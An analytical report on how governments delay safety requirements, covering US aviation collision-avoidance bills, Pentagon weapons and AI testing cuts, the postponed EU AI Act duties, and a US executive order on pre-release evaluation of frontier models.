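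The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2025, and the Defense Department endorsed it. On 23 February 2026, a day before the House voted, the department withdrew its support, citing "significant unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks" (Fox 5 DC, *What is the ROTOR Act?*). The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required.

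The department said that the Senate's version left out changes the two sides had discussed. That may be true, but the Senate had already passed this version when the department endorsed it. The department's public statement does not show whether officials had expected the House to amend it or reconsidered the costs and risks after endorsing it.

The security objection to ADS-B Out has some merit. Roll Call explains that the broadcasts are largely unencrypted and that flight-tracking applications can display them, so an enemy could follow a sensitive flight. The objection is much weaker for ADS-B In, because a receiver does not reveal an aircraft's location. An Army investigation, made public in October 2026, recommended commercial receivers for all Army flights in heavy urban environments. The investigation did not represent the Pentagon's official position, and its recommendation did not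 go as far as the Senate bill.

The cost objection is harder to assess because the department's statement included no figure. Supporters of the bill have cited about $400 for a portable receiver and about $50,000 to equip an airliner. At those prices, equipping all 3,585 Army helicopters would cost about $1.4 million with portable receivers or about $180 million with built-in ones. These totals are rough, since military installations could cost considerably more and the bill also covers transmitters and other services' aircraft. The Pentagon would strengthen its case by publishing its own estimate.

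Some opponents in the House objected to the bill's design. According to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*, Representative Sam Graves argued that Congress should not limit aviation to one technology, and that the bill addressed too few of the NTSB's recommendations. The investigators' simulations showed that a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to give instructions at lower heights, would have cut the risk of this collision by more than 90%, which supports part of his argument.

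In April the House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10. It requires military aircraft to have collision-prevention technology by 2031, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and other special aircraft. It also requires ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions, and AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026) reports that private pilots could use portable units. The NTSB had criticised an earlier draft but said the amended bill would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out. Families of the victims remained opposed, warning in CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* that the bill relies on technology not yet ready for sale. They expect companies to ask for waivers and Congress to come under pressure to postpone the deadline, as it did with automatic train protection.

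On 17 November 2026, Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle with House leaders. It would require aircraft in crowded airspace both to receive and to transmit positions, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). The agreement covers only civil aviation. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the armed services committees are still negotiating the military provisions, and that the largest American pilots' union wants receivers built into the cockpit. The bill text did not yet exist when the senators announced the agreement, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, legislators will have to start again.

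Congress had already exempted a programme from a safety deadline in 2022, in return for other safety improvements. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking and displaying warnings to the crew. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and had warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. It argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer with the same cockpit in all of them, which was a real safety argument but also protected its investment. Congress exempted both versions, but required Boeing to add an improved measure of the wing's angle to the airflow and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing also had to pay to retrofit MAX aircraft already in service, with the work due within three years of the MAX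 10's certification. Families of the crash victims opposed the exemption.

### Judging decisions after an accident

Accident inquiries study decisions whose results are already known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. People who were told that the British had won thought a British victory had been much more likely than people who read the same facts without the ending. This hindsight bias can make a reasonable decision look reckless after an accident.

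By 2003 NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Managers in 2002 had thousands of dangers to consider besides foam, which looks like the obvious one only in hindsight. Hindsight also limits the simulated cockpit alerts, which show what a receiver would have done on the night of the collision but not how often it would have sounded on other nights for helicopters that were no danger. Pilots who hear many needless alerts may start to ignore them.

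Some members of a panel that reviewed NASA's repairs after Columbia argued, in a report published by SpaceRef, that NASA had concentrated on the board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight and neglected the deeper faults in its organisation. They admitted that hindsight "permeates these observations", but they wrote them before the shuttle's next launch in July 2005, so its outcome could not have influenced them. On that flight the tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle.

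Documents written before an accident only partly correct for hindsight. The NTSB's 2008 letter on receivers and the records of close encounters near Reagan National both predate the collision, but an inquiry still selects such documents because they proved relevant, and rejected warnings that came to nothing don't get long reports. It is fairer to ask what officials could have checked at the time and what that would have required. NASA's managers could have asked for pictures of the wing without grounding any shuttles, and the FAA's own rules already required it to review Route 4 every year.

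## Audits of US military testing, from armoured vehicles to AI

A realistic test can sometimes reveal a danger that an accident inquiry would find only after people had died, but the institution has to be willing to run the test and believe the result. In the 1980s the US Army and James Burton, an Air Force colonel, disagreed over how to test the Bradley, a new armoured vehicle that carried infantry into battle.

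### How to test the Bradley

The Bradley carried its crew and a squad of soldiers, along with fuel, cannon shells and anti-tank missiles. Its aluminium armour could stop machine-gun bullets and shell fragments, but not anti-tank rockets, which squeeze a metal lining into a thin, very fast jet that bores through armour. The jet might wound one or two people if it crossed an empty part of the cabin, but it could kill everybody if it hit the ammunition. Nobody knew how many soldiers a typical hit would kill.

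Burton worked in the office of the Secretary of Defense, where he helped start a programme of live-fire tests in 1984. He wanted testers to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys carrying all the fuel and ammunition they would have in combat. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory preferred to begin with separate parts and with vehicles without live ammunition, and to estimate casualties with computer models.

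The Army had serious arguments against firing at fully loaded Bradleys. Each shot might destroy a vehicle and would show only one outcome, which could depend on whether the warhead's jet passed an inch to the left or right of a shell. Engineers could repeat cheaper shots at parts many times, and they didn't need to blow up a Bradley to learn that a direct hit on its missiles would be disastrous. The Army had also never designed the Bradley to withstand anti-tank weapons. It expected crews to survive by moving fast, using cover and fighting alongside tanks, and thicker armour would slow the vehicle down.

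Burton replied that the models left out much of what kills people once a weapon pierces the armour, such as fire, blast and toxic fumes. He argued that without some realistic shots, nobody could tell how wrong the casualty estimates were. He also thought the results could improve the design even if nothing could keep a rocket out, for example by showing engineers that they should move ammunition away from the soldiers. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), he accused Army officials of arranging early tests to make the vehicle look safer than it was. The Pentagon tried to transfer him, and he retired in 1986.

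In 1986 GAO examined the Army's tests of the Bradley, and in 1987 it reviewed the Pentagon's live-fire programmes. In the later review, the auditors judged that only shots at fully loaded vehicles could show directly how different kinds of damage combined, and that such shots had already produced surprises. But they accepted that these tests were expensive and that a handful of shots could not support general conclusions. They also found that the joint live-fire programme had trouble getting vehicles to shoot at.

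The Army's technical doubts justified running cheap tests alongside realistic ones, not in place of them. It planned to buy almost 7,000 Bradleys, so destroying ten would have taken about 0.15% of the fleet. Fear of what a test would show explains the resistance better. However, the evidence for that fear comes largely from Burton, who had fought the Army for years and whose career had suffered for it. After Congress intervened, the Army fired at loaded Bradleys, and it later added armour and a lining to catch fragments.

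### The live-fire law and its waivers

Military Times reports that Congress passed a live-fire testing law in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. The law covers major systems with features to protect their users in combat. The Pentagon can't put such a system into full production until it has fired realistic weapons at the system, loaded with its usual fuel and explosives, and reported the results to Congress. Testers must give priority to assessing likely casualties.

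The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Secretary must also explain how the Pentagon will judge the system's survivability instead, for example by testing parts of it. The President can suspend the law during war or mobilisation.

The Secretary has to issue a waiver before full development begins, which should prevent the late waivers that Dewatripont and Maskin's model would predict. But the Air Force let that deadline pass for its F-22 fighter and then sought a waiver anyway. Congress commissioned a study from the National Research Council, whose committee recommended a waiver in 1995, saying that shooting at a complete, loaded F-22 would be impractical and would yield too little information for its cost. The Army had made much the same argument about the Bradley, but it is stronger for the F-22,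 which was far more expensive and which the Air Force planned to buy only in the hundreds.

Congress had already created an independent testing office in 1983, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It now oversees live-fire tests as well as operational tests, in which a system's intended users try it under realistic conditions. The armed services still run the tests. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the office must approve the operational test plans of every major weapons programme. A service that wants an easy test therefore needs approval from outside the service.

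### How many testers the Pentagon removed

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. In his memorandum, as described by Defense News, he said an internal review had found redundant functions that made it harder for the Pentagon to deploy weapons quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

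Published accounts of the cut differ because they count different things.

| What the source counts | Before the order | After the order | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, in Military Times | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Authorised civilian posts by area, in GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian and military staff, in Defense News | 94 | 46 | not given |

The first row gives a cut of 76%, the second 66% and the third 51%. The third row, from Defense News, counts people in the office, including 82 civilians and 12 military staff, who were to increase to 15. The other two rows count civilian posts, whether or not anyone filled them. The gap between 126 and 89 is harder to explain, but the larger figure, from Military Times (2026), may include administrative posts or posts in two directorates that the office closed, which GAO's table doesn't list separately. The sources agree that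 the order left 30 civilian posts, or 31 with the senior leader, and that the number later rose to 45.

Salaries can account for only a small part of the promised $300 million saving. Even if each post cost $300,000 a year, cutting 96 of them would save about $29 million. The rest would have to come from contractors and other spending. Hegseth ordered the office to end all contractor support within seven days, though it could ask for contractors again after 60 days.

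The office's staff cuts were uneven. The land warfare area fell from 19 civilian posts to 4 and had recovered only to 5 by January 2026, according to the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber programme fell from 10 to 5 and recovered to 9. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals when dealing with the armed services. Less senior staff took on the deputies' duties alongside their own, so testers now have less standing to insist when they tell a general that a vehicle needs another trial.

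### What the June 2026 audit found

GAO studied the effects from January to June 2026. Staff who assess weapons programmes told the auditors that they now had more programmes to watch, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. GAO reports that the end of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the loss of secure rooms made it harder to work on classified programmes.

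The number of programmes under the office's oversight stayed between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025. Some of the 92 programmes were removed because they had finished testing, or because the Pentagon had cancelled them or merged them with others. Others were removed because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. These removals deserve closer examination, because an overloaded office has a reason to reach that decision.

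The office's list of programmes shrank by a smaller proportion than its staff. According to GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the order and almost four in January 2026. This supports what the staff said about their workload, although the ratio is only a rough guide because programmes vary so much in size.

The office covered even less of the Pentagon's fast-track work under the middle tier of acquisition, a procedure that lets the services develop and field equipment without some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, Military Times reports, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. These efforts fall outside its formal mandate, so the staff cuts may not have caused the gap. Staff feared that the services might choose the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests,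 but they described no case in which a service had done so.

GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. Such a case might take years to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to find it. Congress had told the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing a 2026 spending law, but the Pentagon had not submitted that report by May.

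The audit is better evidence of what the cuts did than of why Hegseth made them. His memorandum is the stronger source for his reasons, and it supports the view that testing was cut because it competed with programmes for money and threatened their schedules. The audit documents a lack of resources, but the Pentagon created that lack, so the staff shortage will be a weak defence if a future test is late because nobody is available to review its plan.

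### Whether testing slows weapons down

Hegseth's concern about speed has a factual basis. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable equipment, up from 10 years for the programmes it had studied in 2019. Programme offices often attribute delays to problems found in testing. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a wider reform of weapons buying, including less oversight of testing. He said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was arguing that troops are also in danger while they wait for better equipment.

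In their 2025 report, GAO's auditors attributed the delays to faults in the weapons rather than to testing, which they compared to a canary in a coal mine. In their account, a programme office starts with optimistic assumptions, tests show that the weapon doesn't meet them, and the office then blames testing for the time it needs to fix the weapon. If the auditors are right, removing testers will bring forward the delivery date but leave the faults in place. They recommended involving testers earlier and testing in small steps, which could save time without reducing scrutiny. The Pentagon fully accepted 7 of their 13 recommendations and partly accepted 5.

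Testing can also be slow for bad reasons, such as duplicate reviews, and the June 2026 audit found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes. A fair assessment of Hegseth's policy would compare weapons delivered before and after the change by how long they took to arrive and how many later needed repairs, but too little time has passed to do this.

### The claim about Golden Dome

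Several anonymous sources gave Defense News another reason for the cut. They said the office had provoked senior leaders by deciding to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. Raymond O'Toole, the office's acting director, had sent a memorandum saying he would add it to the oversight list. According to the sources, officials worried that this would slow the project and raise its cost, and took their concerns to the White House. One source said the office heard that the project "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". Hegseth's order cut the staff and replaced O'Toole.

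This account comes from participants whom readers can't identify, so readers can't check whether they stood to lose their jobs. The sources also described Golden Dome as the final provocation after long-standing friction with the armed services. Hegseth's memorandum was written at the time, but it may leave out an embarrassing reason. Both accounts could be true, since a leader may sincerely think an office wasteful and also lose patience with it over one project.

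The dates could help separate the two explanations for the cut. If the internal review began well before O'Toole's memorandum, Golden Dome is unlikely to have been the original reason. If it began afterwards, the sources' account becomes much more credible. O'Toole's decision was also unsurprising, because the law requires oversight of programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, and the Pentagon put Golden Dome at $175 billion. The smaller office will still have to approve Golden Dome's test plans unless the Pentagon finds a way to avoid running it as a major programme.

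If the sources are right, the main reason was the threat to the schedule. Critics also suspect that officials feared what a test would show. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that opposes Golden Dome, told Military Times that officials know the system's interceptors will perform badly in real tests. He offered an opinion about the technology but no evidence of what officials know.

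In 2026 the office also removed its test reports from public view, including some that had been online for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for new reports, but adversaries have had plenty of time to copy the old ones. The law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress. Whatever the motive, the removal makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the remaining testers find.

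### The responsible AI programme

The Pentagon's safety work on AI has a weaker basis than live-fire testing, which is required by law. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 it added six broad tenets, which it calls Responsible AI, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. The department assigned its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to track them, while the armed services and defence agencies were to carry out many of them.

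GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October, examines this programme. In April 2026, almost four years after the plan, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete. Military Times (2026) reports that the division responsible for the programme had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February, and that a department-wide council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The 29 incomplete efforts are not necessarily all late, because some of the work, such as training, may have no natural end. The clearest examples of lateness are in an earlier review by the DoD Office of Inspector General. In June 2024 the AI office had not yet published an implementation plan that the department's 2023 data and AI strategy required, and two documents setting out its authority and the department's AI policy were still drafts. The Inspector General found that, as a result, people elsewhere in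 the department were unclear about what the office was responsible for. By 2026 the office had a formal charter, which GAO cites, so at least some of this work had moved forward.

The Pentagon had also left auditors' recommendations unmet. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and recommended that it set a timeline for doing so. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on this and other earlier recommendations.

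Officials said that the council had stopped meeting because the small division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and advice on managing AI risks across the government. They also said that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation. In August 2025, the reorganisation had moved the AI office from under the Deputy Secretary to under the department's research chief.

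Both reasons point to a lack of resources. The first is fairly convincing, because the division had put off one piece of safety work to do another. The council also stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, so his emphasis on speed can't have caused the lapse, though it may have affected how the department responded. The second reason is weaker, because a reorganisation explains a hiring pause of a few months, but the department authorised the ten posts in 2023. A hiring freeze that Hegseth ordered in February 2025 may explain some of the vacancies, but he could approve exceptions, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. An investigator should find out whether the AI office asked for any.

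The documents also support unclear responsibility as an explanation. The council had no charter stating its duties or how often it should meet, so nobody broke a rule when it stopped meeting. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they faced during the gap. At a hearing in May 2025, while the council was inactive, Representative Don Bacon complained that the Pentagon often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

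Andrew Mapes, an official in the AI office, defended its move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the office no longer had to run its own business office and could work much faster. He was talking mainly about delivering AI systems, and the reorganisation could have speeded up delivery while leaving safety posts empty.

GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, which suggests the teams were looking for them. The ten projects can't represent all 378 AI uses that the department reported, and some were at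 an early stage. The tenets came in a memorandum, not a binding instruction, as review director Alissa Czyz pointed out, so a project that ignores them doesn't need a waiver.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published its report.

### Speed in the 2026 AI strategy

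In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and set new timelines for development. It created a board to remove obstacles, including slow testing and certification, and gave the board power to waive requirements not set by law. The strategy also changed the meaning of Responsible AI. The 2022 plan had presented safeguards as a way to win commanders' trust so that they would adopt AI faster. GAO reports that the new strategy directs the department to use AI models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

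In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The speech and the strategy are direct evidence that the department's leader was willing to accept less assurance in return for speed. They support the view that future safety work may be delayed because it threatens schedules, but they don't explain the delays that existed before he issued the strategy.

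His argument may be correct for some systems. Suppose that an AI tool for spotting enemy drones would save 20 lives a year, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 50 people. A six-month test would find the fault. Waiting for the test would lead to 10 deaths that the tool could have prevented, while skipping it would lead to 5 deaths on average, so the Pentagon should field the tool at once. If the chance of a fault is 30%, skipping the test would lead to 15 deaths on average, so waiting is better. Under a general preference for speed, the Pentagon would field both tools at once, although some early testing might have told them apart.

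The Pentagon can also field a system early and keep checking it, as it did when it ordered mine-resistant vehicles before finishing their tests. Monitoring a system in use does not delay its development, and the department needs such monitoring more when it has tested less beforehand. In GAO's survey, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

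## What governments said when they postponed AI safety rules

The Pentagon uses the AI systems it is responsible for checking, so delaying its safety work can benefit its own projects. Outside the armed forces, most AI rules restrict private companies. When a government postpones one of these rules, it may be protecting companies' investments or trying to keep the country ahead of foreign competitors. It usually isn't saving money for an office it funds. A separate safety fund can therefore help prevent delays when a requirement takes money from a public programme, but it won't reassure a government that fears losing an industry.

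### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties fall on systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of how people use them, and the National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already has to meet EU safety law, such as a medical device.

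A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must find and reduce the risks the software creates and check the quality of the data behind it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists the other main duties. The company must keep technical documents and records, give employers clear information, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the software is accurate, robust and secure. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the rules, before selling the software.

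In July 2026 the EU changed some of the Act's start dates and left others alone.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most duties to tell people about AI systems and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-made content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
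| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No such rule | 2 December 2026 |

The duties on general-purpose models, which include frontier models, were therefore not delayed, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. The postponed rules mostly protect people from errors and bias in particular uses, such as a wrongly rejected loan application.

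### Why the European Union moved the dates

European Union legislators wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they delayed the rules because the technical standards and guidance companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it has met the matching legal duty. Without a standard, the company can still comply, but it has to decide for itself how accurate its system must be, and an authority may later disagree. The missing standards therefore made compliance more expensive and less certain, but not impossible. The American railways had a better excuse in this respect, because the equipment they had to install didn't exist yet.

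Public bodies were responsible for much of the lateness. In 2023 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, gave Europe's standards organisations until April 2025 to produce the standards. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025. The Commission's own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still a draft in July. Like the Pentagon's shortage of testers, this lateness is a weak defence for the officials who caused it. But enforcing the original date would have made companies bear the consequences. Most of them had no part in the delay, although some did through their experts on the committees that write the standards.

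The Commission also wanted to help European industry. It opened the memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) with a commitment to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and lighten the burden of regulation. It then warned that the missing standards could raise costs and slow innovation. In the Commission's account, late standards were therefore one way the Act might hurt competitiveness.

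Neither competitiveness nor the wait for standards seems to explain the postponement on its own. Legislators left the rules on general-purpose models in place and added a new ban. They would probably have eased those rules too if competitiveness had been their only concern, since the rules affect the companies with the most at stake. Legislators also chose not to let the high-risk duties begin soon after the standards were ready, which suggests that, besides waiting for the standards, they wanted to give companies more time and a date they could plan around.

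The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the change, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options an assessment could usefully compare. But the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament later compared two options, a start date tied to the standards and a fixed date, and chose the fixed date, which the Commission had not proposed.

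The Commission estimated that moving the high-risk dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service. That is between 15 and 45 cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. If the lost protection was worth even a euro per person, the loss exceeded the savings. The Commission's memorandum gives no estimate of that loss. A fair estimate would have to allow for weak enforcement. With few authorities in place, some companies would have ignored the duties, so starting on time would have brought only part of the intended protection.

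### Whether a shorter delay was possible

The Commission's November 2025 proposal could have produced a shorter delay. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, the high-risk duties would have begun six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for systems in products. If it never confirmed this, the duties would still have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

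Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun on 1 July 2027, five months earlier than the law now requires. The duties on products would have begun seven months earlier. The proposal had the same final dates as the law, so it could not have caused a longer delay.

Fixed dates have the advantage that companies know when they must be ready. Advising clients on the proposal, the law firm William Fry warned that nobody knew when the standards would be in place or when the Commission would decide, and recommended that companies keep preparing. Six months is also a short time to redesign a complicated system. The telecommunications groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a year after the standards were ready.

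The flexible version might have saved little time. The Commission would have had to decide whether its own guidelines and the standards it had ordered were good enough, and companies would have had a strong incentive to argue that they weren't. A cautious Commission might have waited until the final date.

Industry groups disagreed about how to set the dates. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted them tied to standards and guidance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which legislators adopted. This is only limited evidence of the association's influence, because the Commission had already chosen both as its final dates. The fixed dates also had wide political support. The Council backed them on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees did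 so five days later by 101 votes to 9.

Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the delay, but Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thought it reasonable. Niestadt also reports that small businesses that answered the Commission's call for evidence asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law. More staff for the authorities and standards bodies might have met the businesses' needs with a shorter delay or none, though by November 2025 it was probably too late for that.

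The deferral will also leave some systems exempt after it ends. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling it without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Legislators could have reduced this effect by exempting only systems that were on sale before the original date in 2026.

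The fixed dates may also be postponed. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, legislators will face the same complaint about costs as in 2026. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already seen others gain from waiting. Legislators told the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in good time, but set no penalty for failing to do so.

### The argument over industrial AI

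Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached agreement at 4.30 a.m. on 7 May 2026. According to Jordamøn (2026), in *LLMs on Lockdown*, the talks had nearly collapsed a week earlier over AI in industrial products. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had reportedly lobbied in person to remove regulated products from the AI Act altogether, with support from France and Italy. This account comes from a single post in AI Central, an online newsletter, which is weak evidence for what leaders said in private. But in March several business associations had similarly, and openly, asked the EU to regulate AI in such products through each industry's existing law.

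Their argument has some merit. A manufacturer of factory robots already has to prove that its machines are safe, and under a second set of rules it might have to document the same hazard twice. Germany also has a large machinery industry to protect.

The European Union gave machinery makers a partial exemption from the AI Act. It moved machinery out of the main part of the Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot with an AI safety function is still supposed to meet the same level of protection from the same date, but this now depends on the Commission writing another set of rules on time.

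For other products, the Commission may limit the AI Act's duties where existing law protects people equally well. The lobbying over industrial AI therefore had more effect on which law would apply than on when it would start. It does not explain the delay for recruitment or credit software, because legislators had already supported that delay in March.

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun.

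### The American order that the President put off

The United States has no law like the AI Act. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a frontier model that could find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to a small group of partners. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, but Mythos alarmed some officials, and the White House drafted an executive order on evaluating models before release.

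The draft order would have set up a voluntary scheme, which was weaker than a usual safety requirement because developers could refuse to take part. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that developers would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. The National Security Agency would have run classified tests, and the Treasury would have set up a way for AI companies to share information with people who defend banks, hospitals and other critical services. Several other agencies would have helped decide which models to cover.

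Companies and officials disagreed about the length of the review. Some companies preferred a period such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. After postponing the signing several times, the White House invited technology executives to a ceremony on 21 May, but President Trump called it off that day.

He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that the United States was leading China and everyone else, that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", and that he thought the order "could've been a blocker". His stated reason was national competitiveness, and he did not claim that the tests would fail or that the government lacked the means to run them. This is unusually good evidence of a motive, because the person who made the decision explained it on the day.

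In his explanation, Trump did not say who had persuaded him. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* cites a *Washington Post* report, based on anonymous insiders, that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the President's former AI adviser David Sacks had pressed him at the last minute. They reportedly told him the scheme could slow a technology the economy now depended on. Sacks had earlier said he could accept the order, and the delay surprised White House officials.

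Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop frontier models, so they had investments to protect. They may also have believed what they told the President. Readers can't check what the anonymous sources stood to gain from their account. Musk's company xAI had agreed to government evaluations on 5 May, according to Jordamøn, so he can't have opposed every kind of testing. The President's words and the insiders' account can both be true, because the callers could have cited national competition to defend their own interests.

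Another reason for the administration's difficulty, a former federal official told CyberScoop, was that it had dismissed AI guardrails so often that it had no comfortable way to describe the ones it now wanted. If so, officials who supported testing also had to overcome the administration's earlier promises.

### What changed in twelve days

The President signed the order on 2 June. The text was nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to an editor's note to Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed version. The signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials who must be consulted and cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30.

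The postponement lasted less than two weeks, but the government lost up to two-thirds of its time with each model. The final period is much closer to the companies' 14 days than to the original 90.

Accounts of the 30 days differ. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes them as the period before public release. BGR and the law firm A&O Shearman say the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that need to repair their software. If those partners then have the model for a month before its public release, the government would have about 60 days before the public could use it, and officials would lose less time than the headlines suggested.

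A shorter review may protect more people under a voluntary scheme. Suppose five developers make frontier models, and two would accept a 90-day review but four would accept a 30-day one. The shorter review would cover twice as many developers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long a proper test takes. If the National Security Agency needs three weeks, 30 days is enough, but if it needs two months, it will have to skip some tests or give its opinion before it has finished.

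The order also rules out using the scheme as the basis for compulsory licensing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed this in WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), but he worried about how the government would choose which models to examine. He argued that vague criteria could let an administration punish companies it disliked. His concern was plausible, because the administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. The objection to the scheme's design is sound, but clearer criteria would answer it without postponing the scheme.

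Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Government testing had begun before the order. The Commerce Department's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models, Jordamøn reports.

### Rules for the government's own AI

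Federal agencies also use AI in their own work, where a safety requirement can compete directly with a funded public programme. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that serve as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit.

The budget office gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put minimum protections in place. Agencies have to test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have a way to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these conditions, the agency has to stop using it.

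The Biden administration had set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for similar protections, so the new memorandum gave agencies another 16 months. Many of the protections were the same, and agencies that had prepared for the earlier deadline did not need another year to test the same systems. Some of the delay is still defensible, because new administrations normally rewrite their predecessors' policies.

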